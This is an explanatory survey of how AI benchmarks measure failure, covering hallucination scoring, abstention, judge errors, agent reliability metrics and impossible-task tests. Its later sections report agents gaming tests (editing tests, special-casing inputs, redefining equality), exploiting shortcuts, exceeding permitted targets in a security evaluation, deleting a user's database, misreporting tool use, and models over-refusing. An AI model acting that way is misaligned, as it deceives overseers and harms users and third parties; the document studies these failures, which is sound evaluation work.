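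| Net Score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the shares of right and wrong answers each rose by only 1.8 points. The newer model answers more questions, and on balance the extra answers seem to be right about half the time. With a penalty of one for each wrong answer, the two models would score about the same, but with a penalty of three, the newer model would score lower.

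The choice of penalty can also reverse the ranking of models from different companies. Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions in version 1.1 correctly and 5% wrongly. The table shows both models' scores under each of Kalai and colleagues' penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, per 100 questions | 59 | 68 |
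| Wrong, per 100 questions | 5 | 22 |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 ($t = 0.75$) | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 ($t = 0.9$) | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who will check every answer, such as a researcher looking for leads, but Carbon is much better for someone who will act on the answers unchecked. The calculation assumes that neither model would decline more often if its instructions stated a higher penalty. Fable 5.1 might perform closer to Carbon with such instructions.

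### Declining too often

A model that declines every question is useless, but it gives no wrong answers and would have a recall of 100% on AbstentionBench. In the sample used for *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 3,678 of 8,220 questions were unanswerable, so its precision would be 45%. Including answerable questions therefore exposes the fault, but only if readers look beyond recall. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall because the models they tested generally had high precision. Concentrating on recall becomes riskier as developers start to train models to abstain.

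Over-abstention already affects one of AA-Omniscience's rankings. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. Its name indicates that it has about a billion parameters, and models that small can recall few obscure facts. It probably achieved this rate by declining nearly every question it could not answer, and perhaps some it could.

The Net Score gives less credit for this behaviour, but a model that declines every question still gets zero. Soon after the launch, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had scored above zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have come fifth. By October 2026 the best models scored far above zero, and such a program would no longer be competitive.

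Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but is not among the top three by Net Score. Its Net Score is therefore at most about 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered at least half. This may suit a user who needs to trust every answer, but the 4% figure does not show how many questions would go unanswered.

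Models also decline for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 has a safety mechanism that can pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis ran its overall index on Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of the tasks. Most were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as part of Fable 5's score.

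*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of results. One included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Neither method measures how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, because a model that refuses a biology question under a safety policy may be able to answer it. To measure that, testers would need to record safety refusals separately.

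### How much depends on the instructions

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that described situations in which a model should not give a definite answer. Adding it raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The scores in their main comparison therefore describe models' default behavior, and a company that writes its own instructions could get quite different results.

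They doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, and Kalai and colleagues' examples give that view some support. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays although the question told it to respond only if it knew. When asked ten times, with a similar instruction, to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one, it always answered 2 or 3. An instruction to decline when unsure is of little use if the model does not detect its own uncertainty.

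Published rates can also change with how a developer runs or reports a test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate from its own testing. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), archived copies of the announcement first gave the rate as 4.2%, and a copy saved about two hours later gave 2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra's rate was therefore about a third of Sol's in the earlier copies and about a fifth in the later one. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance.

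### Errors by the judge

The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of responses. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a model with a true recall of $r$ would have a measured recall of

$$0.88\,r + 0.12\,(1-r) = 0.12 + 0.76\,r$$

If the judge's errors were spread evenly, a true difference of 20 points between two models would appear as about 15, and no model could score below 12% or above 88%. But Kirichenko and colleagues report scores close to zero and close to 100% on some datasets, so the judge must be more reliable on some kinds of response than on others.

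Judging errors that differ between models are more of a problem for comparisons. The annotated sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge misreads reasoning models' expressions of doubt more often, part of the 24% drop could be measurement error. The later comparison of six pairs makes it less likely that this explains the whole drop.

Different judges can also follow different definitions. The judge instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "making assumptions" as a sign of abstention, while those in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* are otherwise very similar but omit it. If a model responds, "Assuming your dog weighs 10 kg, give her 50 mg," a judge using the first set could reasonably count this as an abstention, and one using the second could well count it as an answer. Whether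 the response is safe depends on whether the owner notices the assumption.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, the judge also receives the benchmark's label for whether the model should have abstained. The label may help the judge interpret an unclear response, but it may also lead the judge to wrongly classify a response as an abstention because the label calls for one. Judges given only the question and the response avoid that risk.

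*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* scores its own model with a simple text search instead of AbstentionBench's judge, because the model learned to put the exact words "I don't know" in a marked box. The untrained comparison model does not follow this format, so the paper scores it with the judge. Part of any difference between the two models' scores could therefore come from the scoring method. The text search would also miss a response that helpfully asks for the dog's weight without saying "I don't know".

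Stronger judges reduce such errors, but switching to them can make scores from different dates hard to compare. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades AA-Omniscience, along with the graders of two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores across the updated tests, which it attributed to better grading. Claude Fable 5's Net Score on the original questions was 40 at its launch in June and about 43 in the September comparison. The new grader may explain some of this rise of about three points, which is nearly half of the seven-point lead Fable 5 had at launch.

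## How tests of agents measure failure over many steps

An agent that books a flight might search a timetable, read a fare rule, take a payment and update a database. An early mistake can spoil later steps, and conditions can change during the task. Testers therefore run the same task several times, or change the conditions partway through.

### Changing the rules partway through

In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out SAIL-ON, a programme to develop systems that can cope with unexpected changes. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme focuses on novelty that violates an assumption in an agent's model of the world. It sorts novelties by what changes, such as an object, another agent, a rule or a goal.

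One of its tests used the board game Monopoly. Each trial had 100 games against three simple programmed opponents. During one of the games, the evaluators changed something, such as the rent on a property with a hotel or the order of the properties on the board, and kept the change for the rest of the trial. The teams building the agents did not know which changes were possible.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) explains that a detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. Under this strict rule, if an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary games and the change comes in game 50, its chance of getting through the first 49 games without an alarm is $0.99^{49}$, or 61%. The agent could therefore score at most 61%, even if it noticed every change immediately.

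Detection delay measures how long the agent takes to notice a change. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, counts the tasks from the first one with the change through the one in which the agent reports it. If the rules change in game 41 and the agent reports this in game 43, the delay is 3. The best possible delay is 1. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts time steps from the moment the change first becomes observable, and measures false alarms separately in the unchanged environment. Starting the count at that moment is fairer when a change takes time to show, as a new hotel rent in Monopoly might if nobody has built a hotel yet.

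The evaluators also compare performance before and after the change. In Monopoly, they measure performance by the share of games won. *NovPhy* uses the pass rate on the later tasks, after the agent has had time to adapt.

### Results from the Monopoly test

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent looks one move ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position. The estimate uses quantities such as rents and dice probabilities, which the agent updates when it observes a change. An independent evaluator tested the agent against agents from other teams. The table compares it with the best competitor on each measure, using the evaluator's difficulty grades.

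| Change | Detected | Detected, best competitor | Games won | Games won, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Changed values such as rents, easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Changed values such as rents, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
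| Rearranged board or colour sets, easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Rearranged board or colour sets, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

How often the agent detected changes had little to do with how well it coped with them. On the hard rearrangements, it detected only 32% of the changes but won more games than it had under the normal rules. On the hard new kinds of object or action, it detected 48%, twice the best competitor's share, but won only 28.9% of its games, where four equally good players would each win 25%.

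The evaluators kept the details of the changes secret so that they could reuse them, which makes these differences hard to explain. The detection figures also combine missed changes with trials lost to an early false alarm. The agent was specific to Monopoly, and its developers knew that some rule would change.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes another SAIL-ON test, which scores a simulated mission as 1 for a win, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for a failure. If the agent's chance of winning is $p$, it scores $p$ on average by carrying on, so aborting is better when $p$ is below 0.5, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience. But missions that run out of time and missions with friendly casualties both score 0, so the rule does not make an agent more cautious when lives are at stake.

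### Twelve measures for language-model agents

Language-model agents take on much broader tasks than Monopoly, and a change as small as a rephrased request can make them fail. Rabanser and colleagues developed four groups of measures for these agents, twelve in all.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of one task |
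| Consistency | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, against normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats and field names, against normal accuracy |
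| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, against normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence with the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes with confidence on failures (AUROC) |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence with the outcome of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
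| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

The June 2026 version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web searches, use of files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. A second program plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state.

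Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. In separate runs, Rabanser and colleagues either gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, or changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

### Consistency and success in repeated runs

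For outcome consistency, the tester finds the share of runs $\hat{p}$ in which the agent completes a task, and gives that task a score of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

A task has a consistency of 1 if the agent completes it in every run or fails it in every run. A task that the agent completes in 80% of runs has a consistency of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues gave consistent failure the same score as consistent success because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

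A user who needs the same task done five times needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time. If each run succeeds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of five successes in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Testers call this pass^5, and they call the chance of at least one success in five attempts pass@5. The table shows both measures, averaged over 100 tasks, for three imaginary agents.

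| | Always fails the same 20 tasks | Fails each task one time in five | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 1 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% | 0% |

The second agent has by far the highest pass@5. This helps a programmer who can run it five times and pick the version that works, but not an airline that lets it issue refunds, because the first attempt takes effect.

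The measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. Over $K$ runs, the observed success rate varies by chance, and this raises the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat{p}-1)^2\big] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five runs, an agent whose true success rate is 0.8 on every task would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Outcome consistency is therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs. Results may also differ between versions of this study, because Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint.

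The measures of action mix and order show whether an agent reaches its result in the same way each time. If it searches, reads and then books in one run, but reads, searches and then books in the next, the mix of actions is identical, so the consistency of the mix is 1. To measure the consistency of the order, the tester counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. This example takes two changes to a sequence of three actions, so the consistency is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A company that has to audit its agent's work may want consistency, while a user who wants a variety of ideas may prefer less of it.

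### What the study found

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open-ended web searches do, but note that other differences between the benchmarks may contribute.

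Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also favour smaller models, because a task that a weak model fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

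Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but their ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve as much. That ability stagnated or got worse on GAIA and generally improved on τ-bench, though from a low level. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the τ-bench tasks on which a model was most confident, most models did no better than on randomly chosen tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited, and only modestly. A company could not safely use the other models' confidence scores to decide which airline requests a person should check.

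Most models coped well with faults and changed formats. The fault test was milder than its 20% rate suggests, however. According to the published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times, with a probability of recovery of 30%, then 50%, then 70%. The share of calls that end in a fault is therefore

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

If the test ran this way, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent, and about two-thirds of tasks with 20 calls had no lasting fault. High scores show that agents can handle an occasional error, but not how they would perform during a long outage.

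Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and the effect varied widely between models. On τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to only a few possible actions, however the customer phrases it. In an open web search, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to take different steps from the start.

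Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. Severe violations were rare.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare, severe failures. Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

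where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100 and otherwise follows every rule. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other three scores are 0.8 each, an average of all four would be 0.848, compared with 0.850 for an agent that never breaks a rule. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a hard requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

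The safety score leaves out some of the same information. An agent that commits a minor breach in four tasks out of 100 also scores 0.99, since $1 - 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.99$. Someone choosing between these two agents would need the frequency and severity of violations as separate figures.

### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. With 26 airline tasks, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. Running each task five times shows how much an agent varies on those tasks, but doesn't make the tasks more representative. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and passes back the results). They acknowledge that another scaffold could produce a very different pattern of results.

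The study also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for models that supported it. Companies that use a higher temperature to get better answers may see less consistent behaviour than the study reported.

The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgments. Its instructions describe errors that score 6 to 8 out of 10, such as exposing personal data, as "high" severity, but the formula counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. The finding that most violations were low or moderate in severity therefore depends partly on the cutoffs the researchers chose.

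Rabanser and colleagues argue that measures like theirs could have warned of several public failures, including the deletion of Lemkin's database by Replit's agent. This is plausible but untested, because they did not run Replit's agent. The rules they checked were for serving airline customers and answering web questions, so detecting the risk to Lemkin's database would have required a new test with a code freeze and a database the agent could delete.

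Pan, Hong and Xie (September 2026) build on the study in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* without repeating its experiments. They add two properties to the four: whether a system can recover from a failure, and whether people can control it. They also want testers to report how often all $k$ runs succeed, as in pass^5, and to count a justified refusal as a success.

The two groups differ on how much of traditional reliability engineering applies to agents. In that field, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because nobody can list the requests an agent will receive or agree on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues reply that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure and a stated range of conditions. They would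 also require retesting whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Their approach seems practical for an airline agent with a fixed set of tools, but is much harder to apply to a general assistant.

### Tasks that are impossible by mistake

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Some had wrong answer keys, and others had ambiguous instructions, so results on the full set partly measured the benchmark's mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks.

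The errors affected some measures more than others. Rabanser and colleagues found significantly higher accuracy on the 26 checked tasks than on the full set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

Faulty answer keys can make a perfectly calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent correctly completes 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence. If the answer keys for 12 of the 50 tasks reject every correct solution, its measured success rate is $0.9 \times 38/50$, or 68%, so it appears overconfident by 22 percentage points. Its outcome consistency may even rise, because it is scored as failing those 12 tasks every time.

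Low scores on other agent benchmarks need similar checks. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 of its tasks that every agent failed. Only 78 qualified as candidates for genuinely unsolved tasks, and the other 47 needed repair, removal or more evidence. For those 78, the checks established only that one reference solution worked and that the set-up had no visible faults.

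### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

Some researchers deliberately build tasks that no agent can complete as specified. The agent should stop and report the problem. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which studies agents that set up software projects, warns that an agent can instead hide a failure behind passing tests, so that nobody detects the errors.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) makes tasks unsolvable in four ways: requiring private information that the agent cannot get, adding contradictory requirements, removing a necessary tool, or withholding a necessary image.

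In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so it could pass only by breaking the rules.

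In the "one-off" version, a language model changed one expected result. In the "conflicting" version, it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues then checked that the original correct solution and the unchanged code both failed the new tests. They removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two still passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, which involve projects with many files, and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are single programming problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests. Others added a special case for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

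### What makes agents stop

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the strict prompt, o3's rate was still 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so part of the high rate may reflect contradictory instructions. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

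Zhong and colleagues had more success letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from adding special cases. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

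*The Troy Moment* (2026) follows up on this work by keeping the impossible task the same and varying what the agent knows when it has to decide: what other agents have done, whether it faces punishment, and whether someone claims the authority to approve the shortcut.

The pass rate in *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheating. An agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that stops and reports the contradiction. A developer who wants agents to stop and report the contradiction has to check the agent's final message as well.

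### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models stop when they can't complete a task in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*. They ran three strong models on tasks from four existing benchmarks and recorded which tools each model used when it succeeded. They then removed the tools all three had used. For example, if every successful booking used the payment tool, removing it should make the booking impossible.

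This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that over 94% of them were infeasible. Before starting each task, the model had to judge whether it was feasible and output a stop signal if the necessary tools were missing. The false-continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the model continued. The table gives results for five of the nine models, averaged over the four benchmarks unless stated otherwise.

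| Model | Original tasks completed | False-continue rate | False-continue rate on τ-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model but continued on more than half of the infeasible ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the longer chains of actions in τ-bench make a missing tool harder to notice. In their comparison, splitting the work between a model that plans and one that acts cut the average false-continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

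As with abstention, a developer would also need to know how often each model refuses tasks it could complete, because the two models with the lowest false-continue rates completed the fewest original tasks. False-continue rates might be higher in ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent to check whether a task is possible before starting.

### Results that developers report

Anthropic has tested newer models on its own impossible tasks. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview. They show the share of attempts in which the model exploited a shortcut, with and without an instruction not to.

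| Test | Model | No such instruction | Told not to exploit shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better in every comparison, and the instruction helped it in both tests. For Opus 4.6, the instruction came with a higher rate on the screen tasks, so a developer cannot assume that a warning that works for one model will work for another. The coding percentages would fit a test with only 40 attempts, in which case the gap between 45.0% and 37.5% would be three attempts.

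OpenAI built a test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond that target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

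This is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but an observed rate of zero does not rule out rare violations. If a model stays within its limits in all of 100 independent attempts, its true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3%. An agent that handled 10,000 similar tasks at that rate would exceed its limits about 300 times.

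## Why test results may not carry over to deployment

OpenAI's rate of zero describes the tasks in its test. It predicts how GPT-6 Astra will behave in use only if five conditions all hold: real tasks resemble the test tasks, the model was not trained on the test tasks, the test was large enough to reveal rare violations, the model behaves the same way outside tests, and the score measures the harm that matters.

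### The mix of cases changes

Benchmark builders combine whatever datasets are available, in fixed proportions. In deployment, the share of unknown inputs can change from one week to the next. This share affects how many alarms are real and determines which threshold is best. Suppose an open-set classifier has two possible thresholds. The lower one wrongly rejects 2% of known images and accepts 50% of unknown ones. The higher one wrongly rejects 10% of known images and accepts 10% of unknown ones. The lower threshold makes fewer total errors when less than a sixth of the images are unknown, and the higher one makes fewer when the share is larger.

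| Share of unknown images | Mistakes per 1,000 images, lower threshold | Mistakes per 1,000 images, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 100 |
| 10% | 68 | 100 |
| 25% | 140 | 100 |

The lower threshold is better when fewer than about 17% of the images are unknown. A developer who chose it on a test with few unknown images would have the wrong setting if the share of unknown images later rose to 25%.

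The error rate on unknown inputs also depends on what kind they are. If a detector accepts 80% of near-OOD images and 10% of far-OOD ones, it accepts 24% of all unknown images when a fifth of them are near-OOD, and 66% when four-fifths are.

Operators usually have no labels for incoming images, so they cannot see accuracy fall. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, tried to detect a change in the share of unknown images, those from classes the classifier does not cover, using its confidence scores alone. The classifier covered the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the unknown images came from 166 classes in an older version of ImageNet. Each test was a stream of 4,000 images. The share of unknown images was 1% in the first half and rose to a fixed level between 2% and 25% in the second. A monitor examined the stream in batches of 100 and had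 to report the change.

The simplest monitor tracks the average softmax score, but the average can stay the same while the spread of the scores changes. A better monitor compares the whole distribution with a reference from a period when the system was known to be reliable. If the scores in the current batch have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the difference between two normal distributions with those values is

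$$\text{KL} = \log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

This is zero when the two distributions match. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, it rises to 0.81, while a monitor of averages would register nothing. (Because scores cannot exceed 1, Jafarzadeh and colleagues adjusted the calculation for distributions that are cut off at that point.)

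All the methods that used the distribution of scores did much better than the one that used the average softmax score. But with the threshold set high enough to avoid every false alarm, the best method still missed the change in 5.68% of tests. Even when 25% of the images were unknown, the methods did not always report the change in the right batch, because some unknown images get the same scores as known ones.

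Small changes in the share of unknown images are hard to detect, even for a monitor that recognises every unknown image. If 1% of images are unknown, about 26% of batches of 100 contain two or more unknown images by chance. If the share rises to 2%, about 60% do. The monitor would therefore still need several batches to tell the two shares apart. Larger batches make the change easier to detect, but they delay the warning.

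These results come from one network from 2020. Guglielmo and Masana later found that confidence scores behave very differently in newer networks, so operators would have to test such a monitor again on their own classifier. The monitor could also react to blurred photographs of known classes, because blur lowers the scores even when the share of unknown images hasn't changed.

### Matching a test of language models to real requests

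For language models, the mix consists of the requests that people send. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest weighting each result by how common that type of request is:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, these categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests gives estimates of about 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 requests. The model failed about twice as often on hateful or toxic requests in the test, but users would encounter about six times as many of those failures because such requests are also more common.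 The calculation assumes that the test requests are as hard to handle correctly as real ones in the same category, which may be wrong if the test's builders wrote them to provoke failures.

A developer with access to past conversations can avoid that assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI replays them. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and compare the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

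In 13 comparisons where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right seven times, about as often as a coin toss would be.

The replays predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

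Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. If the software had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For this release, changes in what users asked were therefore a smaller problem than differences in the conditions in which the model answered. That might not hold for a release with new features, which could attract requests that no earlier conversation contains. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

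Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead, but the forecasts are somewhat less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### What is new to a model trained on the web

Anyone can check that the labels in CIFAR-10 don't include raccoons, but when a company trains a model on a large part of the web, people outside the company can't make the same check. CLIP, for example, was trained on pictures and captions that almost certainly included many raccoons. If a tester gives it the labels "dog", "frog" and "bird" and shows it a raccoon, the animal is not on the list of labels, but it is not new to the model.

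A test of this type measures whether the model can tell that none of the listed labels fits. This ability is useful for sorting photographs, but the test result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an object that is missing from the web, such as a part for an unreleased machine. Detectors are also harder to compare on such a test. COOkeD, which combines CLIP with an ordinary classifier, may owe some of its success on "unknown" classes to having learned about them, which a detector trained only on ImageNet cannot do.

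For language models, the main concern is contamination, in which test questions or their answers appear in the training text. Yu and colleagues warn that as models train on more of the internet, they may already have seen examples that their builders believed they had kept out of the training data. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 89% used fixed data, which has more time to spread as a benchmark ages.

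Contamination can make a model's failure behaviour, as well as its accuracy, look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly and states 80% confidence in each answer, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it has memorised a quarter of the test and answers those questions correctly with full confidence, its measured accuracy is 70% and its average confidence is 85%. It then appears overconfident by only 15 points, although it is still overconfident by 20 points on new questions.

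Test builders have three main remedies, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The published test entering the training text | The facts may be on the web anyway, the model's developer may see the questions during testing, and outsiders cannot check them for errors |
| Dated questions, about events after the training data ended | The model having read the answers in training | Testers need a reliable end date for each model, and the questions cover only facts that have changed |
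| Newly generated questions | The model having memorised the exact wording | The type of problem may still be familiar, and generation can introduce errors |

Testers can check for contamination by comparing scores on public and private questions of the same difficulty. The average gap of 0.2 points on AA-Omniscience suggests that publishing some of its questions had little effect. But a small gap doesn't show that the private questions cover material missing from the models' training data, since both sets could draw on sources that are equally common in it.

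Questions with known dates give the best evidence that a particular fact is new, but they need constant replacement. Yu and colleagues report that some benchmarks already take fresh material from news sites and forums. Generated questions are easier to replace but need checking, as Zhong and colleagues found with their altered programming tests.

In some tests of failure behaviour, the right response depends on the details of the task. A model may have been trained on many accounts of missing tools, but it still has to detect that a particular task lacks a payment tool. Contamination therefore affects these tests less than it affects factual questions, provided that the builders vary which tool is missing.

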